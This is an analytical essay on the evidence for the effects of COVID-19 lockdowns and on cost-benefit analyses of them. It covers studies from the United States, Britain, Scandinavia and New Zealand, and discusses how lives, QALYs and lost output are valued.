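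The economists Goolsbee and Syverson used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customers at 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May. Visits fell by about 60% overall. A simple comparison of each business with and without an order suggested that orders cut visits by about half. When they compared businesses within the same commuting area in the same week, the effect shrank to about 7%. They attributed only 7 of the 60 percentage points to the orders. Visits also fell more where more people had died, and the busiest shops lost the largest share of their customers, which would be expected if people were avoiding crowds.

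Lifting the orders had a similarly small effect. Visits fell by about 8% when an order began and rose by about 5% when it ended, so lifting an order did not by itself bring most customers back.

But this estimate leaves out some of what governments did. States without a stay-at-home order had often closed schools or restaurants. An order in Illinois may also have frightened people in Iowa, and the method would count their caution as voluntary. Goolsbee and Syverson mention another study that attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies but could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier. Visits to shops are also an imperfect measure of the economy, since the data leave out factories and do not show how much each customer spent.

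A small effect on visits could still have had a large effect on the epidemic. Suppose R starts at 2.4 and falls in proportion to visits. If voluntary caution reduces visits to 47% of normal, R is 1.13 and infections keep growing. If an order reduces them to 40%, R is 0.96 and infections shrink. Real transmission doesn't follow visits this closely, but the last few points of a reduction can matter much more than the first few if they bring R below 1.

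Syverson still saw a sound economic argument for restricting contact more than people would on their own. He told Chicago Booth, his business school, that people take only the precautions that are worth it to them and don't fully count the harm of infecting others.

### Separate measures and pooled studies

Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated the effects of eight measures in 41 countries: three limits on the size of gatherings, two levels of business closure, school closures, university closures and stay-at-home orders. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of this and similar studies, a few measures reduced R by as much as 40%, most reduced it by between 10% and 25%, and stay-at-home orders had a relatively weak effect.

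Such effects multiply, so one measure that cuts R by 40% and three that cut it by 25% each would reduce an R of 3 to about 0.76 (3 × 0.6 × 0.75³). A stay-at-home order adds little if workplaces and schools are already closed, but the lockdown as a whole can still be effective. Alexander finds these estimates plausible as evidence that compulsory measures lowered R in the short run. He does not think the number of people who would have died without those measures can be inferred from them, because R would not have stayed at 3 while people watched hospitals fill up.

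*The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* (Stokes, Turner and colleagues, 2022) compared nine measures in 130 countries using recorded deaths. According to *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?* (Yanovskiy and Socol, 2022), the study found that early school and workplace closures prevented about 1.5 deaths per million people a day. In a country the size of Britain, that is about 100 deaths a day.

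Yanovskiy and Socol, who oppose lockdowns, also quote a much more negative review. In a January 2022 working paper, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled published studies and concluded that "lockdowns have had little to no effect on COVID-19 mortality". They estimated that, on average, stricter policies in Europe and the United States had reduced deaths by 0.2% and stay-at-home orders had reduced them by 2.9%.

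Critics objected to the three economists' choice of studies. The economists left out studies based on epidemic models, including Flaxman's. This is defensible because those results depend so much on assumptions, but in many of the studies they kept, the effect of orders is hard to measure because worse outbreaks tended to bring stricter orders. They also counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, so their headline result covers much more than orders to stay at home or close workplaces.

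The other main criticism is that Herby and colleagues gave more weight to studies with smaller margins of error, and a single study dominated the 0.2% average. A study with a small margin of error can still be biased. In the example of the two regions, adding data from a hundred similar pairs would make the estimate very precise, but it would still wrongly suggest that lockdown kills people. The review is reasonable evidence that comparisons between places do not show a large, consistent effect on deaths, but it is much weaker evidence that lockdown had no such effect.

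### Had British infections already peaked?

Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, studied the timing of infections instead of comparing policies. He estimated the smooth curve of daily infections that best fit the recorded deaths, given the usual time from infection to death. He did not assume that infections changed course on the date of any policy. By early May 2020, this method suggested that fatal infections in Britain had been falling substantially before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, they seemed to have started falling only a day or two later.

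Wood and colleagues applied the method to ten countries in a 2025 paper. In most waves, infections peaked before the lockdown or fell without one. The exceptions were the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. But before the first lockdown, R was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. Elsewhere it was mostly around 1, so it is less certain that infections would have kept falling without further measures.

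Three influential British models, including the one behind the Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths, instead showed infections surging until just before lockdown. Wood and colleagues think assumptions about R explain the difference. After a lockdown, people at home soon have no relatives left to infect, while key workers go on infecting others. Key workers then account for a growing share of infections, so the average R falls and then partly recovers. Flaxman's model kept R constant after lockdown, which Wood thinks distorted its estimates for the weeks before. When Wood let R vary smoothly in the same model, it showed infections falling before lockdown. A similar change to the model behind the Inquiry's figure gave the same result.

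The fact-checker Full Fact suggested that Wood got an earlier peak because he assumed a longer time from infection to death. Wood and colleagues replied that he and Flaxman used essentially the same estimate. A better objection is that a smooth curve might blur a sudden collapse in infections on 23 March and place the peak too early. Wood tested for this and judged his dates robust. He also acknowledged that the death figures include patients who caught the virus in hospital, which could shift the estimated peak in either direction.

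The strongest support for Wood comes from REACT-2, a large survey that asked people in England with antibodies when their symptoms had begun. It put the peak slightly earlier than he had. This evidence doesn't depend on the delay between infection and death, but it does depend on people's memories. Wood's account therefore seems more likely than one in which infections surged until the lockdown. The official advice of 16 March may still have helped prompt people to change their behaviour.

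Even if infections peaked before the lockdown, it could still have saved lives by making them fall faster. Every 1,000 infections at the start of a decline lead to 9,000 more if R stays at 0.9, but only 1,500 more if it stays at 0.6. Wood accepts that lockdown can only have lowered R further. Sweden's first wave lasted longer than Britain's and had several smaller peaks, which is consistent with lockdown having sped up Britain's decline.

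### Norway, Denmark and Sweden

Norway and Denmark locked down in mid-March and Sweden did not, though the three countries have similar institutions and incomes. The Norwegian School of Economics' *Comparing Norway and Sweden* describes how Steffen Juranek and Floris Zoutman used Sweden to estimate what would have happened in the other two without lockdowns. Hospitalizations followed a very similar pattern in all three countries until about two weeks into the lockdowns, then rose much higher in Sweden. They estimated that with Swedish policies, Norway would have had more than three times as many COVID-19 patients in hospital at the peak, and Denmark would have had 2.5 times as many deaths by 21 April.

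The two-week delay is about what one would expect if the lockdowns prevented infections, which makes the comparison more convincing than most. But it covers only three countries, so any other difference that appeared in the same weeks, such as outbreaks in care homes, could be mistaken for an effect of policy.

*Business Cycle and Health Dynamics during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bjørnland, Jensen and Thorsrud, 2024) found that the widely used Oxford tracker of lockdown policies was unreliable. The tracker did not show Sweden as much more relaxed than Norway in spring 2020. Bjørnland and colleagues recoded every policy change, as did two outside coders working independently, and the revised index shows a clear difference. Any study that compared the two countries using the original figures would have had little recorded difference in policy from which to estimate the effect of lockdown.

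They also found that Norwegians began travelling less five days before the national lockdown of 12 March, and that nearly half of that month's fall in movement came before the lockdown. To separate the effects of voluntary caution from those of policy, they built a statistical model of daily infections, deaths, movement, restrictions and economic activity, then simulated the spring under different conditions. The table adds the deaths implied by their assumed infection fatality rate of 1%.

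| Norway, to the end of May 2020 | Infections | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | About 10,000 | 100 |
| Swedish policy | About 120,000 | 1,200 |
| No restrictions, but people still cautious | About 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| No restrictions and no extra caution | Over 3 million | Over 30,000 |

In these simulations, Norway's restrictions saved about 1,100 lives compared with Swedish policy, nearly 12,000 compared with no policy, and about 30,000 compared with unchanged behaviour. Bjørnland and colleagues call such simulations suggestive rather than conclusive. The 10,000 infections are reported cases, perhaps 40% of the true number in March and April, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the totals.

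The effect of policy looks much larger here than in Goolsbee and Syverson's study, but the two studies measured different things. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated how a stay-at-home order affected shopping, while the Norwegian study estimated how all restrictions together, including school closures and travel rules, affected infections.

Bjørnland and colleagues found that an unexpected tightening of the rules in Norway reduced infections and deaths but also lowered economic activity, by about 0.4% of quarterly GDP for three deaths prevented. Norway had so few infections that a tightening could not save many lives. A similar study of Belgium, where the epidemic was far worse, considered a tightening that prevented about 1,000 deaths. An order to close shops costs roughly the same however many people are infectious, but it saves far more lives when many are.

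Norway's restrictions as a whole had a larger effect on health relative to their effect on the economy. Output would have fallen anyway, because Norway depends on trade with countries that were also in recession. The contrast with Sweden also shrank over time. By mid-2022, Sweden's cumulative excess mortality since 2019 (deaths above the expected number) was lower than Norway's.

### Agreement and dispute about the first wave

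Critics and defenders of lockdown agree on more than the headline figures suggest. Lewis considers Flaxman's estimate worthless, but he accepts that transmission fell substantially in all 11 countries and thinks government measures probably had a significant effect. Bjørnland and colleagues find large benefits from restrictions, but they also think the early "do nothing" forecasts grossly exaggerated what would have happened without them. Few researchers would now claim that legal orders alone saved three million lives in Europe.

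Researchers still disagree about how much lockdown orders added to the effects of advice and fear, and whether Britain needed a lockdown to make infections fall. The effect of orders probably differed between countries, since how cautious people are without an order depends on how early they become frightened and whether they can afford to stay at home. Orders can also account for a different share of the lives saved than of the economic damage. In Norway, restrictions seem to have mattered more for health than for output, so a cost-benefit analysis can't simply use the same percentage for both.

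## How the costs and benefits of a lockdown are calculated

Economists have two main ways to judge whether a lockdown is worth its cost. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, they divide the cost by the health gained to get the cost per death averted or per year of life saved, and leave others to decide whether that cost is acceptable. In a cost-benefit analysis, they also value the health gained in money and subtract the costs from the benefits.

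### What a death averted is worth

The usual unit of health gained is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life in full health. Someone who would have lived ten more years at 70% of full health loses seven QALYs by dying now. The NHS in England normally pays for a treatment only if it costs no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained, a threshold set by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). At £30,000 per QALY, preventing a death is worth £300,000 if the person would have lost ten QALYs.

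American government agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The VSL would then be $10 million, which is roughly the figure the agencies use. This is more than twenty times the £300,000 above, largely because NICE's threshold reflects what a limited health budget can buy, while the VSL reflects what people would give up from their own incomes.

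### An invented lockdown

Suppose a lockdown costs £200 billion. The table shows what the deaths it averts are worth under different assumptions, all invented.

| Deaths averted | Value at 10 QALYs per death and £30,000 per QALY | Value at £2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | £120 billion | £800 billion |
| 20,000 | £6 billion | £40 billion |

The lockdown is worth its cost only if it averts 400,000 deaths and each death averted is valued at £2 million. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, the same lockdown would cost £50,000 per QALY if it averts 400,000 deaths and £1 million per QALY if it averts 20,000.

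The number of deaths averted matters most, because it varies by a factor of 20, while the value placed on averting each one varies by a factor of less than seven. Halving the cost to £100 billion would change the answer in only one case, 400,000 deaths at the NICE threshold. The number of deaths averted depends on what people would have done without a lockdown. It would be near 400,000 if Britons had carried on as normal, and near 20,000 if most of them had been careful anyway.

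Lost output is usually the largest cost of a lockdown. Like deaths, it has to be compared with what would have happened without an order, since frightened customers would have stayed away anyway. Wage subsidies mostly move this loss from workers to taxpayers, so adding the whole furlough bill to lost output would count much of the same loss twice.

Delayed medical care is another cost. In April 2020, referrals for cancer investigations in Britain were down 70% and planned hospital admissions were down 75%, according to an article on VoxEU. But without a lockdown, overwhelmed hospitals would also have postponed this care, so only part of the harm is due to lockdown. Closing schools costs almost nothing in the year it happens, apart from the time of parents and teachers, but pupils who learn less may earn less for forty years. An analysis that covers only 2020 therefore leaves out most of the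 harm to them.

These calculations rarely include the loss of liberty. Economists could estimate it by asking people what they would pay to avoid confinement. If 67 million Britons would each have paid £1,000 to avoid three months of it, the loss would be £67 billion, more than half the value of averting 400,000 deaths at the NICE threshold. Godfrey-Smith would probably not be satisfied with such a figure, because he thinks that some activities, including contact with other people near the end of life, help make life worth living, and that a society has a particular duty not to limit the kinds of life open to young people.

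### American estimates from March and April 2020

Some economists were valuing the benefits of social distancing before the end of March. In *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, Greenstone and Nigam (2020) used the Imperial College model's projections to estimate that moderate distancing, similar to the best mitigation package in Report 9, would save 1.7 million American lives by October. About 630,000 of those people would otherwise have died because intensive care units were full.

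At the standard $10 million each, the 1.7 million lives saved by distancing would be worth $17 trillion, the figure in Bloomberg's *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful* (2020). Greenstone and Nigam instead used a value of a statistical life that falls with age, which reduced the total to about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household. About 90% of this benefit would go to people aged 50 or over. Fortune (2020) reported that distancing could "save the country $8 trillion", but that figure was the value of the deaths averted, before subtracting lost output.

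In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, Thunström, Newbold and colleagues (2020) subtracted lost output from the benefits of distancing. Using information available on 3 April, they assumed that distancing would cut contacts by 38%, a figure based on Australian measures against influenza in 1918. Their output forecasts came from Goldman Sachs.

| United States | Without distancing | With distancing |
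|---|---|---|
| Infections | 287 million | 188 million |
| Deaths | 2.18 million | 0.94 million |
| Lost output over 30 years | $6.5 trillion | $13.7 trillion |

The 1.24 million lives saved are worth $12.4 trillion at $10 million each. Distancing increases lost output by $7.2 trillion, which leaves a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion.

This result depends heavily on the value placed on each life. Distancing is worth its cost only if the average value of a statistical life (VSL) is at least $5.85 million. Thunström and colleagues point out that Greenstone and Nigam's values, which fall with age, average only $4.51 million per life saved. At that value the 1.24 million lives are worth $5.6 trillion, and the net benefit of $5.2 trillion becomes a net loss of about $1.6 trillion. Many people cited both studies in favour of distancing, but together they imply that it was not worth its cost.

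The result also depends on whether hospitals are overwhelmed. Thunström and colleagues assumed that 0.5% of infected people would die while hospitals could cope, and 1.5% of those who fell ill beyond hospitals' capacity. If the rate had stayed at 0.5%, distancing would have saved only about 500,000 lives, worth $5 trillion, which is less than the lost output. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* contains a similar result for Britain, on the assumption that a vaccine would arrive in January 2021. No length of lockdown was worth its cost if hospital capacity was unlimited, but with limited capacity, a lockdown that ended between November 2020 and October 2021 was worth it on average.

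In this model, distancing saves lives in the first year, but output never fully recovers, so the costs continue indefinitely. The costs outweigh the benefits if both are counted over 63 years instead of 30. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, therefore makes distancing look better. It makes climate policy look worse, because most of the costs of climate policy come first.

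Both studies assumed that people would not have become more cautious voluntarily, so they overstate what official measures could achieve. But they compared lives with money at the height of the uncertainty. Ministers did not need to wait for blood surveys before commissioning such a comparison.

### Was Britain's lockdown too expensive?

In June the economist David Miles and two health researchers reached the opposite conclusion about Britain. Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID 19*, compared a range of assumptions and found that the lockdown had cost more than it gained in all of them. Miles went through the case most favourable to lockdown in the article on VoxEU:

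1. Without the lockdown, 500,000 people would have died, as in the Imperial College scenario with no change in behaviour. About 60,000 did die, so the lockdown saved 440,000.
2. Each of them would have lived another ten years in full health. At £30,000 per QALY, the total is £132 billion.
3. Output in 2020 would be 13 or 14% lower than the year before. If the lockdown caused two thirds of that fall, it cost about £200 billion.

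Miles considered these assumptions far too generous. He thought it "wildly unlikely" that people would not have changed their behaviour, and many of the dead had other illnesses, which would reduce the loss to about five QALYs per death. The cost estimate also omits lost output after 2020, missed medical care and disrupted schooling. The calculation uses different counterfactuals for benefits and costs. It credits the lockdown with preventing all the deaths that people's own caution could have prevented, but attributes only two thirds of the lost output to it.

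The low end of the range, 20,000 lives saved, is no better supported, and *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* describes it as arbitrary.

Miles defends £30,000 per QALY by arguing that the NHS uses this figure for cancer, heart disease and dementia, and that a lockdown is also a health measure. Richard Layard and colleagues had valued a year of life at £750,000 in their own study of when to end the lockdown. Miles replies that if they were right, NHS spending should be a huge share of national income, yet no country spends close to that much. This is a strong argument against £750,000, but it does little to rule out £60,000, which British officials often use and Miles accepts as plausible.

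He says the lockdown probably still cost too much at three times the NICE figure, but that is true only if it saved far fewer than 440,000 people. In his most favourable case, the lockdown breaks even at about £45,000 per QALY, so at double the NICE figure its benefits would exceed its costs.

The NICE threshold may also be the wrong value to use when the whole economy is affected. A writer in the New Zealand Herald criticised a similar study there for treating the economy like the budget of Pharmac, the agency that buys the country's medicines. A hospital that spends too much on one drug has to refuse another patient, whereas most of the output lost in a lockdown would have gone on meals, holidays and clothes. People may be willing to give up more of those to save a life than a health service can afford to pay.

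Greenstone and Nigam based their estimate of the benefits on the same Imperial College model as Miles and colleagues, so little of the gap between the two estimates comes from what researchers learned about the virus between March and June. Most of it comes from the different values they placed on a life. At Greenstone and Nigam's average of $4.51 million, or roughly £3.5 million, the 440,000 lives in Miles and colleagues' example would be worth about £1.5 trillion instead of £132 billion.

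### Adrian Kent's reply

Miles and colleagues also considered whether to keep the lockdown for another 13 weeks from mid-June. They assumed that weekly deaths, then 1,230, would fall by 30% a week under lockdown and reach 13 by mid-September. In their worst case for easing, weekly deaths would rise by 15% a week and reach 7,572. They compared the deaths during the 13 weeks with the cost of the lockdown. For a longer lockdown to be worth its cost, a QALY had to be worth between £220,000 and £3.7 million.

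Kent (2020), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected in *Counting the costs of COVID-19* that this method gives the same value to both situations in September. A country with 13 deaths a week and falling is obviously better off than one with 7,572 and rising, but the calculation leaves out this difference. Kent rejected the common argument that a second wave would waste the sacrifices of the spring, because those costs were already sunk. The advantage is that a country with few infections still has a choice, and better options may turn up. This is the option value of a lockdown, which Miles and colleagues had left out.

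Kent gives the example of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors knew by June could save some patients. If they had known earlier, it might have prevented 4,000 to 5,000 British deaths, or about 8 to 10% of the total. If researchers found one such treatment every three months, each cutting deaths by 8%, a patient who caught the virus in March 2021 would be 22% less likely to die than one who caught it a year earlier. A vaccine would make waiting far more valuable. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* reports that Israel's first two lockdowns cost between $3.1 million and $10.6 million per death prevented, compared with about $61,000 for its first vaccination campaign.

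Miles and colleagues replied in a later draft that a lockdown leaves fewer people immune, so easing it would be more dangerous if there was still no vaccine. Kent accepts this, but points out that it matters only to the extent that a vaccine or better treatment is unlikely. Miles and colleagues therefore needed to estimate how likely either was and defend the estimate.

He also shows that the method can give opposite answers depending on the period chosen. Suppose that 100 people died last week and that a week of lockdown costs as much as 100 deaths. Deaths fall by 30% a week under lockdown and rise by 15% without it. If ministers consider one week at a time, a lockdown next week would mean 70 deaths instead of 115. That saves 45 lives, fewer than the 100 needed, so they stay open. In the sixth week a lockdown would save 90, still too few. But if they consider all six weeks together, lockdown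 means about 206 deaths and staying open about 1,007. Lockdown then saves 801 lives at a cost equal to 600 deaths, so it is worth it. Considering one week at a time leaves out the lives that each week of lockdown saves later.

Kent also objects that Miles and colleagues counted only deaths. He guesses that for every death, 3 QALYs might be lost to ordinary illness and another 10 to lasting after-effects, which would at least double the harm. He admits that these numbers are crude. The estimate for after-effects assumes that 2% of patients lose two years of life expectancy and a fifth of their quality of life for five years.

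Kent called the work valuable as a starting point for academic discussion but "highly irresponsible" as policy advice. He did not claim that the lockdown had been justified or should have continued. Deaths in Britain kept falling over the summer as restrictions eased, so the advice to ease in June looks sounder than the method used to reach it. Kent's point about option value also looks stronger in hindsight, because the UK approved a vaccine that December.

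### Joffe's change of mind

Joffe, who works in intensive care for children, strongly supported lockdowns when the pandemic began. By early 2021 he had concluded that they did at least five to ten times as much harm as the virus could. He measured both harms in wellbeing years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction for one year. Healthy people typically rate their lives at 8, and Joffe assumed that someone at 2 is indifferent between living and dying, so a year of healthy life is worth 6 WELLBYs.

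To calculate the benefit for the whole world, he assumed that half of its 7.8 billion people would catch the virus, that 0.3% of those would die and that each would lose five QALYs. That makes about 360 million WELLBYs. His costs add up to about 1.8 billion:

- **Recession:** 1.2 billion. He expected the world to lose $50 trillion of output over ten years. Governments would have spent 40% of that, and he assumed that every $100,000 of public spending buys one QALY.
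- **Loneliness:** 333 million, from two months of lockdown for four billion people.
- **Unemployment:** 280 million.

Joffe attributes the whole recession to lockdowns. He defends this by arguing that a recession would have been unlikely without them, particularly if officials had kept people's fear in proportion, and that output collapsed within weeks of the orders. But fear spread during the same weeks, and Goolsbee and Syverson attributed only a small part of the fall in customer visits to American businesses to the orders.

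If lockdown orders caused a quarter of the harm on Joffe's list, their cost would fall to about 450 million WELLBYs, not much more than the benefit. But if voluntary caution caused most of the recession, it would also have prevented many of the deaths, so the benefit of the orders would be smaller too. Joffe's ratio of five to one is therefore unreliable, but correcting it doesn't show that lockdowns were worthwhile.

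Joffe also reworked an American estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who had added up the total damage from the pandemic. They valued 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, or $4.4 trillion. Joffe valued the same deaths at five QALYs each and $100,000 per QALY, or $0.3 trillion. He then treated the whole $7.6 trillion of lost output in their estimate as the cost of lockdown and found that it far exceeded the benefit.

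### One more week

Most of these studies compare a whole lockdown with none, but by late April ministers more often had to decide whether to extend one. A lockdown's total benefits can exceed its total costs even if it lasts far too long. Suppose the first four weeks cost £60 billion and bring benefits of £150 billion, while the next four cost another £60 billion and bring £30 billion. The full eight weeks have a net benefit of £60 billion, but stopping after four would have a net benefit of £90 billion.

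The economist Robin Hanson gave a condition for the best length in Overcoming Bias' *2 Lockdown Cost-Benefit Analyses*, an April 2020 post on his blog. Let P be the cost of prevention and H the harm the disease still does. The total loss, P + H, is smallest when the last pound spent on prevention reduces harm by exactly one pound. In percentages, this means that

% fall in harm from 1% more prevention = P/H

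If a lockdown costs £200 billion and the remaining harm is £100 billion, making it 1% longer costs £2 billion, so to be worthwhile it has to reduce the harm by at least £2 billion, or 2%. The same rule applies to crime. If 1% more spending on police and prisons reduced crime by only 0.3%, the best level of spending would be the one at which a country loses about three times as much to crime as it spends on preventing it.

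In October 2020, Hanson estimated in *Optimum Prevention*, on Overcoming Bias, that Americans were losing 5.3 times as much to prevention as to the disease. At that ratio, prevention could be at the right level only if 1% more of it would reduce harm from the disease by 5.3%. Respondents to his online polls typically estimated a reduction of 0.1%. He concluded that either the polls were badly wrong or the country had spent far too much on prevention. Online polls are weak evidence about epidemics, and his estimate of prevention losses includes those from private caution, which a government can't switch off. But the condition is correct, so a minister needs an estimate of how much additional prevention would reduce harm.

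Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, accepted the condition as a tautology but thought it was of little use. In Marginal Revolution's *The non-linearity of Covid-19 response* (2020), he argued that a country is either beating the virus or losing to it and "can't just choose a point along a smooth curve." Starting from 1,000 infections, an R of 1.1 leads to about 63,000 more infections over twenty rounds, while an R of 0.95 leads to about 12,000, so reducing R by 14% prevents about 80% of them. An effect as large as Hanson's 5.3 is possible when R is near 1, but a little more prevention may achieve very little when R is far from 1.

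Estimates of how long a lockdown should last vary as widely as estimates of the total. According to *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a review of published studies, the economist Robert Rowthorn calculated that a ten-week lockdown was the best choice for Britain only if each life was valued at more than £10 million.

### Five extra days in New Zealand

On 20 April 2020 New Zealand's cabinet extended the strictest level of its lockdown, level 4, by five days. The New Zealand Productivity Commission's *A cost benefit analysis of 5 extra days at COVID-19 alert level* (2020), dated 2 May, compared the extension with moving straight to level 3, using only information available when cabinet made the decision. It is a rare marginal analysis of an actual decision.

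There were about ten new cases a day, and the extension would roughly halve that number. The benefit depended on R at level 3. If R was exactly 1, daily cases would stay constant, so starting from a lower number would avoid 2,738 cases and 30 deaths over 18 months. If R was below 1, which the commission thought most likely, the extension would avoid only 159 cases and two deaths. The commission still used the higher estimate, a gain of 239 QALYs, worth about NZ$8 million at the Treasury's value of NZ$33,000 each.

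The extension cost NZ$489 million in lost output, and about half as much again because businesses would recover slowly. Another 420 QALYs would be lost because more people would become anxious or depressed. The net cost was NZ$741 million. The extension would have had a net cost whatever the value of a QALY, because the estimated loss of mental health was larger than the gain from avoiding COVID-19. A higher value made the net cost slightly larger. However, the commission had simply assumed that lockdown increased anxiety and depression by half.

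The commission left out the fall in road deaths and sports injuries during lockdown. It reasoned that people normally accept these risks because they value the freedom to travel and play sport, so fewer injuries are not a pure gain when the law has taken that freedom away. This is one of the few places where these studies give weight to liberty.

In *A critical error in a report on lockdown timing risks undermining future*, Steyn, Plank and four other disease modellers (2020) pointed out a more basic fault. The commission had assumed that if R was above 1, the country would need a second lockdown whether or not it extended the first. But when cases are few, an outbreak can die out by chance even if R is above 1. If each case has a 70% chance of leading to a chain of infections that dies out, the chance that all the chains die out is about 3% with ten cases (0.7¹⁰) and about 17% with five.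 According to the modellers, five extra days of lockdown could raise the chance of elimination by up to 30 percentage points.

The modellers cite Treasury estimates that output falls by 40% at level 4 and about 10% at level 1. Another four-week lockdown at level 4 instead of level 1 would therefore cost about NZ$7 billion, and the extension would pay for itself if it made such a lockdown about 10 percentage points less likely. This means it is not safe to conclude that the extension had a net cost of NZ$741 million. It could still have been a poor choice, because the figure of 30 points is an upper limit and a failure to eliminate the virus would not always have led to another full lockdown.

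The commission had tested its model by changing one number at a time, including the fatality rate, the date of a vaccine and the speed of economic recovery. It found that the costs of the extension far exceeded its benefits in every test. Such tests cannot account for possibilities that the model leaves out. The New Zealand Herald reported that Murray Sherwin, who chaired the commission, stood by the analysis.

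### Schools and other measures

A lockdown combines many measures, and some may be worth their cost when others are not. In *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were*, Irons and Raftery (2024) estimated the effects of 11 measures in American states during 2020. Although the title uses the term "cost-effective", their paper is a cost-benefit analysis in the sense used here, because they put a money value on infections and deaths as well as on the restrictions.

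Irons and Raftery first estimated how many people in each state had the virus each week. They then estimated how much each measure reduced transmission, allowing for how people changed their behavior out of fear, and searched for the combination of measures with the lowest total cost. School closures slowed the virus, but pupils learned less, and Irons and Raftery calculate that this will cost the country at least $2 trillion in future output.

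The best combination included mask mandates, public testing, contact tracing, distancing orders and workplace closures when infections rose. Schools would have closed only for their usual 16 weeks of holidays. This combination would have reduced the total damage in 2020 from $4.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion and probably saved over 100,000 lives.

Irons and Raftery found only two earlier cost-benefit studies of school closures that included lost learning. Both found closures worthwhile in more severe epidemics but not in mild ones. Those studies included few or no alternatives to closures, which matters because preventing the spread of a deadly virus may be worth a great deal of lost learning if closing schools is the only way to do it, but if masks and testing can prevent most of the same infections, closing schools as well sacrifices a lot of learning for little extra protection.

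Irons and Raftery say in a footnote that closing schools briefly at the start of the pandemic and making up the time in the summer might still have been worthwhile, because pupils would not have missed any teaching. The best combination was identified in hindsight, and few states could have offered enough tests for it in March 2020. The study's policy data come from the Oxford tracker, which Bjørnland and colleagues found unreliable for Norway and Sweden.

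### The old, the young and the poor

Most of the people who died of COVID-19 were old, so the estimated benefit of a lockdown depends heavily on the unit used to value the lives it saves. Suppose one policy saves 1,000 people who would each have lived another five years, and another saves 200 who would each have lived another fifty, all in full health. The first policy is worth five times as much if everyone is assigned the same value of a statistical life (VSL), but the second is worth twice as much if the benefit is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

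Joffe denies that counting QALYs discriminates against the old. He cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that if life is good, more of it is better, and that a year of life should therefore count equally whoever lives it. This argument addresses discrimination by age better than discrimination by disability. The New Zealand Productivity Commission noted that eight of the country's first 14 deaths were in a home for people with dementia, and estimated that a resident with severe dementia lost only 0.66 QALYs by dying. The estimate was low partly because such residents had little time left and partly because a year with severe dementia counted as 55% of a healthy one. The commission eventually used five QALYs per death, but a government that applied the method strictly would give people less protection because they were already ill.

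Some researchers count deaths on both sides instead of putting a price on lives. Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lives saved and lost in the first six month of the US*, compared the COVID-19 deaths that American policy may have averted with deaths that the economic downturn may have caused. This method still leaves open how to weigh deaths at different ages, because people who die after losing a job are usually younger than those who die of the virus.

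Adding up costs and benefits also hides who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Thunström and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this distribution, and that low-paid service workers would lose their jobs first and probably suffer the worst illness too. A lockdown with a net benefit of £50 billion could still be unfair if pensioners gain £150 billion and waiters lose £100 billion. Wage subsidies can make a lockdown fairer by spreading the loss among taxpayers, but nothing comparable existed for children who missed school.

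### False precision

Thunström and colleagues estimated a net benefit of $5.16 trillion, to the nearest $10 billion. In the last eleven days of March, Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast for the fall in American output in 2020 from 3.8% to 6.2%. A fall of 8.5% would have eliminated the net benefit. They published the break-even point for nearly every assumption, but newspapers and politicians are more likely to repeat the single figure.

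A calculation can still be useful even if nobody trusts its result. At £2 million per death, the hypothetical £200 billion lockdown would have to prevent 100,000 deaths for its benefits to match its cost. A minister who knows this can ask advisers whether a legal order would prevent that many more deaths than advice and voluntary caution alone. The minister can also ask how many of those deaths the order would only postpone, and whether a treatment or vaccine is likely to arrive in time to save those people.

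## Norway's cost analyses of 2020 and how they look now

On 12 March 2020 the Norwegian government closed kindergartens, schools, universities, hairdressers, gyms and pubs, and banned cultural and sporting events. It did not order people to stay at home, as Italy had done and France and Britain soon would. Thirteen days later it appointed a committee to estimate the costs and benefits of such measures. Steinar Holden, an economist at the University of Oslo, led the committee, which produced its first report in two weeks and its second in May. It later wrote several more, according to a 2022 report published under its Norwegian name, Ekspertgruppen for samfunnsøkonomiske vurderinger av smitteverntiltak.

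In an interview with The Local, *Why Norway won't have a second lockdown*, Holden put the cost of the March measures at 27 billion kroner (€2.5 billion) a month, a figure that also includes losses from people's own caution. The committee first estimated the cost of the measures alone at 24 billion, so it attributed only about a ninth of the loss to caution. That share was probably too low. In its second report, the committee cited bank data showing that spending had fallen by 29% in Denmark and by 25% in Sweden, which had no lockdown. If Norwegians had behaved like Swedes, they would have lost much of the 27 billion even without the measures.

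### April: a conditional case for mitigation

The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) commissioned the committee's first report, *Samfunnsøkonomisk vurdering av smitteverntiltak* (2020), which came out on 7 April. The committee compared mitigation, which it called "brake", with a long suppression, meaning six months of strict measures followed by a year of somewhat milder ones. Under mitigation, schools would reopen and much of the population would catch the virus.

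Long suppression would cost 186 billion kroner in lost output in 2020, compared with 68 billion for mitigation, a difference of 118 billion. But suppression would save about 85,000 years of life, which the committee valued at 120 billion, and spare the health service 25 billion. In 2020 alone, suppression was therefore slightly better.

The committee reversed this ranking by looking ahead to 2030. Earlier recessions had left people out of work for years, so it expected the total loss of output to be four to seven times the loss in 2020. Even with the multiple of four, the extra cost of long suppression rises from 118 billion to 472 billion, far more than the gain in health. The case for mitigation depended on this forecast of lasting unemployment.

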